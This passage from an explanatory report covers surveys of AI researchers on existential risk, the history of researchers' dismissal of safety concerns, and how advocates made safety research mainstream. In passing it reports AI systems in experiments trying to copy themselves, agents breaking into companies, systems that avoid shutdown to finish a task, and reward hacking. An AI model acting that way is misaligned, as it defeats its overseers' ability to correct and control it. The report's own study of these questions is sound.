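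The median answer to the general question then doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinions may not have changed much. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until half of them choose 10% or more, and then jump. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for 2023, and the 2024 mean was 18.3%.

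These specific questions also combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts worded them this way to include any outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, even if some people survived. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 10% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. People often drop the distinction when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

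In a 2023 study that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those from people who had received a different prompt. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a median of 5% would become something like one in 20 million.

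AI Impacts doubts that they would. It points out that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would have typed 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. The first point shows that respondents weren't just rounding up a tiny number, but other answers suggest that many had no stable number in mind before they were asked. In the fourth survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The definitions differ, but hardly by enough to explain a 56-year gap.

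AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates, so it would be unwise to base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%. But the forecasts do refute the once common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously.

### Researchers who don't reply

Every result so far comes from the minority who replied. The share of all invited researchers who want more priority for safety is

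*s* = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

where *r* is the response rate, *p* is the share of respondents who want more, and *q* is the share of non-respondents who do. In 2023 about 15% replied and about 70% of those wanted more. If no non-respondent agreed with them, the true share was 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5%. If every non-respondent agreed, it was 10.5% + 85%, or 95.5%. For the fourth survey, with its 10% response rate, the range is even wider, from 7.2% to 97.2%.

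Neither extreme is believable. According to the formula, the 2023 majority for more safety research would disappear if *q*, the level of support among non-respondents, were below 46.5%, about 23 points lower than among respondents.

Self-selection can easily produce differences that large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023, though the wording and date also differed slightly.

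A higher response rate doesn't make a survey representative if the invitation list is selective. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several anonymous rounds, in which they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% took part, twice the rate of AI Impacts' fourth survey. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the team had looked for people who worked on the harms or governance of AI, and let some nominate themselves, so the result is a poor guide to what the average NeurIPS author thinks.

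AI Impacts has better evidence than most that its respondents are fairly typical. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so even a 20-point difference between their answers and everyone else's would have changed the total by less than one point. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so correcting for their lower response rate would make researchers look more worried.

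AI Impacts accepts that researchers interested in safety were probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them were among the 70% who wanted more safety research, support among the other respondents would be (70 − 10.3) / 89.7, or about 67%. If the non-respondents had similar views to these other respondents, support among all invited researchers would also be about 67%.

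Some opponents may have skipped the survey on purpose. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey say why, and two of the twelve who did gave reasons such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from present problems. AI Impacts suggests that such motives might account for roughly 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks this unlikely. If none of those people wanted more safety research, the share who want more would fall to about 61%.

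So a figure between 60% and 70% is a reasonable guess for 2023, provided that the remaining non-respondents were merely busy. That assumption is the weakest step. AI Impacts' best evidence for it is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of catastrophe as everyone else, 5%. But this evidence concerns the extinction question, and even those respondents were interested enough to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about the future of AI, so people who deleted the email may care less.

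AI Impacts has paid respondents $50 and says it could test whether non-respondents hold different views by offering some people much more and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and offering each of them $100. If opinions stayed the same as the response rate rose, the remaining non-respondents would be much less of a worry.

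That experiment would not help with people who are never invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also ignored her invitation, and suspects that the survey attracts junior people with less email to answer. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably reaches too few researchers at frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

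Interviews provide some evidence of more specialised opinion, but not enough to fill the gap. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at such research for internal use. If that happens, surveys of published authors would miss more and more of the people who know those systems best.

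### From concern to research

The figures for 2023 suggest that many researchers who believe the risk is real and want others to study it don't study it themselves. About 70% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted safety to get more priority, 10.3% had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 1.5% of the papers at the three main conferences were about safety. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a researcher can write several papers a year and the paper count used a narrow definition of safety. Still, the difference between 70% and 1.5% is too large for definitions alone to explain.

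Many researchers may not know enough about AI safety to join the field. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* asked respondents to rate their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (hearing of it for the first time) to 4 (having worked on it). On average they reported moderate familiarity, even with a broad definition of safety. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew the least about these concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

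Field's result could mean that explaining the arguments would win people over. It could equally mean that people who are already worried read about safety, while those who find the idea silly don't. AI Impacts' results slightly favour the second explanation, because researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of catastrophe as the rest. But the two studies could both be right, since knowing the vocabulary of safety research is different from having thought about the future of AI. A better test would follow the same researchers over time to see whether learning the concepts changed their minds, and then what they worked on.

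Researchers can also say that society should prioritise safety more without giving anything up themselves. AI Impacts didn't ask them which other research should get less priority, or whether they would change subject. Doubling the number of safety papers in 2023 would have brought their share of the conference programme to 3%, and a researcher could have wanted that while continuing to work on image recognition.

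## Why did most AI researchers set the subject aside for so long?

Scientists warned from the 1950s onwards that people might lose control of intelligent machines, but hardly any AI researchers worked on the problem until the mid-2010s. Most leading researchers thought the danger was too remote to study usefully. Their careers also depended on publishing at conferences that rewarded measurable gains on familiar tasks, which early safety research could rarely offer.

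### Early warnings

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. He discussed programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, with tactics those people hadn't foreseen.

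Wiener reasoned that a learning machine might act faster than its makers could understand its actions. An off switch wouldn't help if they found out too late that they needed to use it, so they would have to be sure before starting the machine that its purpose was the one they really wanted. He imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped production and goes bankrupt. Wiener's concern is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

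I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added an argument about speed. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

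Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition about control. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good's argument was therefore a reason to hurry as well as a warning. He also found it curious that people so seldom made the passage's point outside science fiction, and the association with science fiction later helped researchers dismiss it.

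### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics in the following decade.

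The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments in a fast-moving field, whereas AI researchers openly described their own field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

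Overall, the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. One of its groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman didn't give that explanation in their interim report. The closest they came was the remark about slow progress.

But the panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to minimise unexpected outcomes. It discussed making machine reasoning easier for people to follow, and preparing for criminals or hostile governments who might use AI to write better malware. Some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. All of this would count as safety research under the wide definition, even though the panel rejected the catastrophic scenario that motivated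 the narrow one.

At least one member, the machine learning researcher David McAllester, took that catastrophe seriously. He thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of researchers who shared the concern. But Selman recalled in later talk slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. The panel did have a lasting result. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) recounts how the study of that name grew out of it.

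### The reception of Russell and Bostrom

Warnings also began to come from inside AI in 2013, when Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's leading textbook, started speaking publicly about the risk. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have disastrous effects, and that work on preventing them should begin long before anyone could build it.

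Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates soon expressed similar fears. Their fame drew attention to the subject, but critics could easily answer that none of the three was an AI researcher. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) began by pointing this out, and Popular Science drew the same contrast in its headline, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

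That answer didn't work against Russell. David Krueger, who was starting out in deep learning at the time, recalls that his colleagues instead dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning. Deep learning had just begun to succeed after years on the margins, and Krueger thinks its leaders didn't want to hear that its success might be dangerous. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they were polite, then told him about their own work on computer vision.

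Krueger is not a neutral witness, since he now works full-time on a project called Evitable and writes about the political feasibility of stopping AI. But readers can compare his account with what the leading sceptics said at the time.

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was at least as dismissive as Krueger remembers. In *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview that Robohub reposted in February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might arise in hundreds or even thousands of years. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he went further, complaining that such fears were already causing leaders to misallocate resources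 "to address a phantom".

Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, also thought the danger was remote, but he gave more technical reasons. At a symposium in December 2015, he said machines wouldn't have the drives that make people harm each other (Conn, 2015, *The AI Wars*). He didn't rule out catastrophe, but he said in a question-and-answer session that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen," as quoted in City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*.

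Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, was changing his mind. MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) introduced an interview with him by saying that worried people misunderstood the state of computer science. In answers quoted in a forum post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he said that some people grossly overestimated the progress so far and that nobody builds AI by having it improve itself. A comment under the post nevertheless described Bengio and LeCun as approving of other people thinking about the problem. A doctoral student in Bengio's lab wrote that Bengio had "moved on this issue". The student was apparently Krueger himself, so the remark isn't independent support for his memory of Bengio softening early, but it does show that he didn't invent the change in hindsight.

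None of this confirms the story about Russell. Ng, LeCun and Bengio talked about timescales and how machines work, though people are more likely to disparage a colleague's methods in private than in an interview. The story is at least plausible. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that types of model, such as deep learning, guide and organise the field's research. If so, researchers may well have given less weight to someone they identified with an older type of model.

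Not all researchers dismissed the subject. At the 2015 symposium Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for starting safety research early, and even Ng said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI. Conn concluded that the speakers mainly disagreed about when to start. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had just distributed Musk's $10 million for safety research, so she had reason to emphasise agreement. But AI Impacts' 2016 survey also found that 47% of respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research more. Many researchers seem to have considered the subject reasonable but preferred to leave it to others.

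### Etzioni's poll

The argument about what researchers believed peaked in 2016. That March, AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on behalf of Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, and it quoted Bostrom's definition of the term, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied.

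| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from the survey | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He reached this conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

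Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting one of the best-known advocates of safety research as unworried. Bostrom himself thought experts gave too little probability to late arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell noted that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

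They also pointed to an earlier survey by Bostrom. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is better evidence than Etzioni's survey, but it doesn't show that most experts feared extinction, since a bad outcome can fall far short of catastrophe. Also, only 31% of the people Bostrom approached across all groups replied, compared with 41% in Etzioni's survey.

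The forecasts hardly conflicted. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, reported that Dafoe and Russell had compared the two sets of results in detail and found them similar. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his interpretation and wrote that time would tell.

The poll couldn't have settled the matter even if everyone had accepted Etzioni's horizon. His third category grouped researchers who expected superintelligence in 30 years with those who expected it in 1,000. The first group might reasonably want safety research to start immediately, since it could take decades, while the second might agree with Ng.

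### The scientific objections

In his comparison with Mars, Ng claimed both that dangerous AI was centuries away and that nobody could yet do useful work on it. Safety advocates mostly answered the first claim. Muehlhauser, replying to LeCun, agreed that any catastrophe was probably decades off and said that he and Bostrom had never claimed otherwise. Dafoe and Russell argued that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore climate change. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about his own field, but not that Ng was wrong about his.

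Later systems are stronger evidence against Ng's forecast than the story about Rutherford is. In 2015 he supported the forecast by noting that translation programs were trained on far more text than any person could read, yet still translated worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Researchers did find important new methods, but within years. LeCun has since said in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* that language models surprised people in the field, including him. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. "Decades away", LeCun's estimate in Castellanos's *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (2017), is still defensible, but "hundreds of years" is now hard to defend.

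Ng's second claim, that he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away, was stronger at the time. Neither Wiener nor Good had given him an experiment to run, and Legg's answer was only a promise that early work would give researchers a framework. The objection is much weaker now because researchers can study dangerous behaviour in existing systems.

Others objected that the problem was undefined. LeCun didn't want to discuss human-level intelligence because, he said, he didn't know what it meant. Wiener's argument avoids this difficulty because it applies to any machine that acts too quickly to correct and has a purpose slightly different from its owner's. The AAAI panel members who wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion treated the vagueness as a reason to do research. But forecasts do depend on definitions. Even now that systems are better, researchers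 give very different dates depending on whether they're asked about tasks or occupations.

LeCun and Etzioni also questioned why an intelligent machine would do anything its owners didn't want. According to *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, Etzioni complained that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". LeCun saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Dafoe and Russell answered that the danger comes from giving a powerful system an objective that leaves out something people care about, as with Wiener's bottle factory, and doesn't require malice or consciousness.

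Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but companies have since built agents that act with little supervision, because customers find them useful. Some of those agents broke into real companies in the summer of 2026. LeCun's point about self-preservation is less settled. Krueger writes that AI systems in experiments have tried many times to copy themselves elsewhere. Such experiments can show that a model will do this under certain conditions without showing that it has any lasting drive to survive.

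In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni said that scientists should assess statements about AI risk "based on data". In 2016 there were no data on how superintelligent machines behave, so he collected data on opinions. Dafoe and Russell compared safety researchers to nuclear engineers, who analyse possible meltdowns without waiting for one. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear engineers can test the parts of a reactor they have designed, while safety researchers had no design to examine.

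Researchers now have systems to test, and can check whether a model deceives its overseers or games its objective. But no experiment can safely test whether a system would cause human extinction. Wiener saw the same difficulty with machines that learn to fight nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone by the time the machines had enough real experience to learn from. Researchers can only test intermediate steps, and people can still reasonably disagree about how well those results apply to much more capable systems.

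Finally, according to Krueger, critics often dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy. This was a weak objection to its argument, which could be sound whatever its author's field, and Wiener and Good had said similar things. The complaint had some merit, though, because a machine learning researcher couldn't easily turn the book into a project. In his slides, Selman suggested more practical work, such as proving limits on a system's behaviour or building separate modules to monitor it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed practical research problems for machine learning in 2016. The interpretability and red-teaming papers that now fill the conferences are engineering or experimental science, so the complaint no longer applies to most of the field.

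Selman gave a different reason for the change in mood about five years after the panel. Machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years, and many researchers felt that progress was accelerating. He noted that the field hadn't predicted this, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks before the networks succeeded. The panel had taken comfort from slow progress, but its members had no way to guarantee that progress would stay slow.

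### What conferences rewarded

Even a researcher who found the replies convincing had professional reasons to work on something else. The best evidence comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), which examined what 100 influential papers presented as valuable. These were the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, chosen because they both reflect and shape what the field admires.

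Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, then added other values as they found them. For example, they labelled a sentence "efficiency" if it praised a method for running faster. They also recorded whether each paper connected its work to a social need and whether it mentioned possible harm.

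| What the papers contained | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as a merit | 96% |
| Generalization, or working well on new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| A rigorous link between the work and such a need | 4% |
| Any mention of possible negative effects | 2% |

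Two of the 100 papers mentioned harm, and only one of those discussed it. Papers on face-swapping and on generating video didn't mention deepfakes or misleading videos. None of the 100 mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues also found that 55% of the later papers had authors from companies, up from 24% ten years earlier.

The labels involve judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time on which values a sentence expressed, but once Birhane and colleagues corrected for chance, agreement on the values in a paper was only moderate. This matters little for a result as lopsided as 98 papers to two, or for performance, which the annotators found in almost every paper.

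A bigger limitation is that Birhane and colleagues studied only highly cited papers, so they couldn't show that stressing performance helped a paper get cited. Less-cited papers may have stressed it just as much. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), a follow-up study, leaves the relation between values and citations for future research. Researchers who didn't mention harm in a paper may also still have been concerned about it, because conference papers are short and nobody expected them to raise the subject.

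Reviewers' expectations are part of the explanation. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers treat beating every previous system as a noteworthy contribution, or even a necessary one. A benchmark makes this easy to judge, even for a reviewer with no opinion about the future of AI. Each benchmark has a fixed set of test problems and a rule for scoring answers, so a researcher who raises accuracy from 90% to 92% can put the result in a table next to everyone else's.

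Someone who wanted to publish on loss of control in 2014 had to persuade reviewers that the danger was real, that a small experiment on existing systems was relevant to it, and that the proposed remedy would still work on a much more powerful system. A busy reviewer could reject the paper on any of these points, and there were no earlier benchmark scores that the author could show they had beaten. An ambitious doctoral student therefore had reason to choose a subject like image recognition instead.

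Benchmark research itself didn't always meet high standards of evidence. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) reviewed 2017 NeurIPS conference papers on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Only 32% gave confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance, and none explained how it had calculated them. Few papers fully demonstrated that their algorithm worked. Critics who called safety claims untestable were therefore partly holding them to a standard that ordinary papers could miss and still get published.

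Benchmark results could still change researchers' minds. Neural networks were out of favour for years, but the field embraced them after a deep learning system called AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012. The early safety researchers couldn't persuade the field this way, because preventing a catastrophe doesn't produce a benchmark score. Safety topics with measurable results did better. Adversarial robustness, which researchers can measure as accuracy on deliberately altered images, was the largest safety topic at the three main conferences from 2020 to 2022.

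NeurIPS has since made it harder for authors to ignore harm altogether. Its checklist now asks whether they discuss both the positive and negative effects of their work on society. *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (2025) reports expecting none of the listed harms and says the research might save computing power. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) reports no known direct path from its theory to any specific effect. Both answers are reasonable for theoretical work. But authors can write them after finishing the research, so the question gives them little reason to choose a different project.

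## How have advocates tried to make safety a normal part of AI research?

Advocates have framed their concerns as technical problems, funded work on them, brought experts together to write joint reports, and tried to win over individual researchers. The technical problems and the funding have visibly affected what researchers publish. There is much less evidence that a report or an essay has led any researcher to change topics.

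### The Puerto Rico meeting

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before, held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in Puerto Rico. Attendees helped draft a list of research topics, which became the basis of an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the published version of the list, reports that the letter collected over 8,000 signatures. Signatories supported a research programme without having to accept any forecast about superintelligence.

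The list starts with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divides the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirements doesn't also do something unwanted. If a robot vacuum cleaner's goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, for example, it can dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again.
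- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct the system after it starts running.

The long-term half of the list applied the same four headings to much more capable systems. Under the heading "control", Russell and colleagues pointed out that a system choosing the best way to finish a task will tend to avoid being shut down, because it can't finish the task once it is off. By reusing the headings, they presented the loss of control as a harder version of problems that software engineers already had.

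Russell and colleagues also argued that early safety research was ordinary prudence. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and a modest investment in safety research is likewise justified if there is a non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks. This is a fair reply to people who thought such systems were probably a long way off, but it doesn't address Ng's other objection, that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem. Premature research might achieve nothing, unlike an insurance policy, which pays out after a fire.

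Russell and colleagues took care to connect their research agenda with the AI establishment. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, gave feedback on the draft, and Russell and colleagues described the agenda as a continuation of the panel's work. They quoted both the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. They also quoted a 1994 paper co-written by Etzioni, later a leading sceptic, which warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues vigorously disputed.

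In December 2015, Conn wrote for FLI that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year, and that most now agreed it was better to consider it sooner rather than later. AI Impacts didn't run its first survey until 2016, so its results can't show how much opinion had changed or whether the meeting was responsible. The list did influence later safety research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda concerned with human extinction, describes many of its proposals as ways to address the 2015 priorities.

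### From a worry to an experiment

The 2015 list named areas of research but few experiments that a machine learning researcher could run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed some. Its six authors all worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley, so colleagues could not easily dismiss them as philosophers. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems, and argued that researchers could discuss these without invoking superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

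They described five problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Turn off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
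| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Researchers studying side effects turned a general worry into an experiment. The worry, which is also behind Wiener's bottle factory, is that a machine will ignore whatever its designers forgot to mention. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses one point for every second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds but breaks a vase, while a detour around the vase takes six. The robot scores 6 on the direct route and 4 on the detour, so training it to maximise its score will teach it to break the vase.

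The designer could deduct points for broken vases, but a real building contains too many fragile things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general:

score = task reward − *λ* × *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the state of the room at the start, *s*ₜ is its state now, *d* measures how different the two are, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If breaking the vase adds 1 to *d* and *λ* is 3, the direct route scores 3 and the detour scores 4. The box moves on either route, so its effect on *d* cancels out. The robot now scores higher by going round the vase, although nobody gave it a rule about vases.

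In this simple version, the robot also loses points for changes it had no part in, so it may try to stop people from moving the furniture. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can cause damage, for instance if the robot is carrying something heavy when it stops. The result also depends on how the designer measures change, since a spinning fan could count as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time.

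Another option was to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, so that it wouldn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, captures how precisely an agent's actions can determine what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses would add only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

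Amodei and colleagues proposed testing such ideas in a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past obstacles such as vases. The obstacles would be in different places each time, so the agent couldn't memorise a safe route. If it learned to avoid them without explicit instructions, researchers could try more complex environments.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated environments. In one, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the agent must get from one place to another without making an irreversible change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also tested two standard learning algorithms. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward, but they failed when that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the omission.

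Poor scores on the gridworlds gave safety researchers a baseline to improve on, and the gridworlds' creators suggested that such environments could become a benchmark. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* reports that one method, inverse reward design, had some success at avoiding side effects by treating the given reward as incomplete.

The experiment also left out much of the original worry. In a gridworld, the designers decide in advance which changes are harmful and check whether the agent avoids them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* points out that in a real environment, an agent would have to understand the value of everything around it relative to its task. Success in a gridworld would be a first step, but it wouldn't show that anyone knew how to teach an agent this understanding.

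The five problems have lasted well as a way to organise research. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses them eight years later, though it notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on whole systems. Scalable oversight has also become one of the largest safety topics at the three main conferences.

### The name "AI safety"

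Krueger claims in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that advocates adopted the name "AI safety" to gain legitimacy, and he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example.

The paper only partly supports this. Amodei and colleagues openly mentioned concern about superintelligence, and they put "AI safety" in quotation marks as a phrase already used in public discussions. They also gave a scientific reason for choosing modest examples, saying that precise problems are easier to study. But precise problems are also more respectable, so they could have chosen them for both reasons. Krueger's claim is about the wider community, so the motives of six people can't prove or disprove it.

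Krueger describes specific problems with the broad term "AI safety". When he wrote his doctoral thesis in 2021, "AI alignment" was replacing it because "alignment" referred more clearly to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him they worked on alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff". Krueger also says that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" in order to dismiss fears about unemployment and extinction. He thinks early efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in language models made this easier. Some people have switched to the term "AI security". If he is right, the broad meaning that made safety acceptable to engineers in 2015 later made it easier to attack politically.

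### Money and training

Researchers who find a problem interesting still need a salary while they work on it. Advocates have tried to support them through field-building, which means deliberately enlarging a research area with grants, training and jobs. A grant can pay for a doctoral student to spend several years on safety, and the student may later teach others.

Donors began to offer substantial sums in 2015. For that year, Conn lists Elon Musk's $10 million for safety research through FLI, $15 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and $1 billion for the launch of OpenAI. Conn expected OpenAI to let some of the field's top minds work on safety. OpenAI later also built some of the systems that most worry safety researchers.

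Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become the most prominent donor associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, though the article is critical of the field. The article adds that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most independent safety organisations depend on donors who already worry about advanced AI.

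Some of that money pays for training. MATS, the mentoring programme, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, and is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer. Its students do publish, as its lead in the count of conference papers shows, but nobody knows how many of them would have gone into safety research without it. ChatGPT appeared around the time applications rose, and it probably made many young researchers curious about safety on its own.

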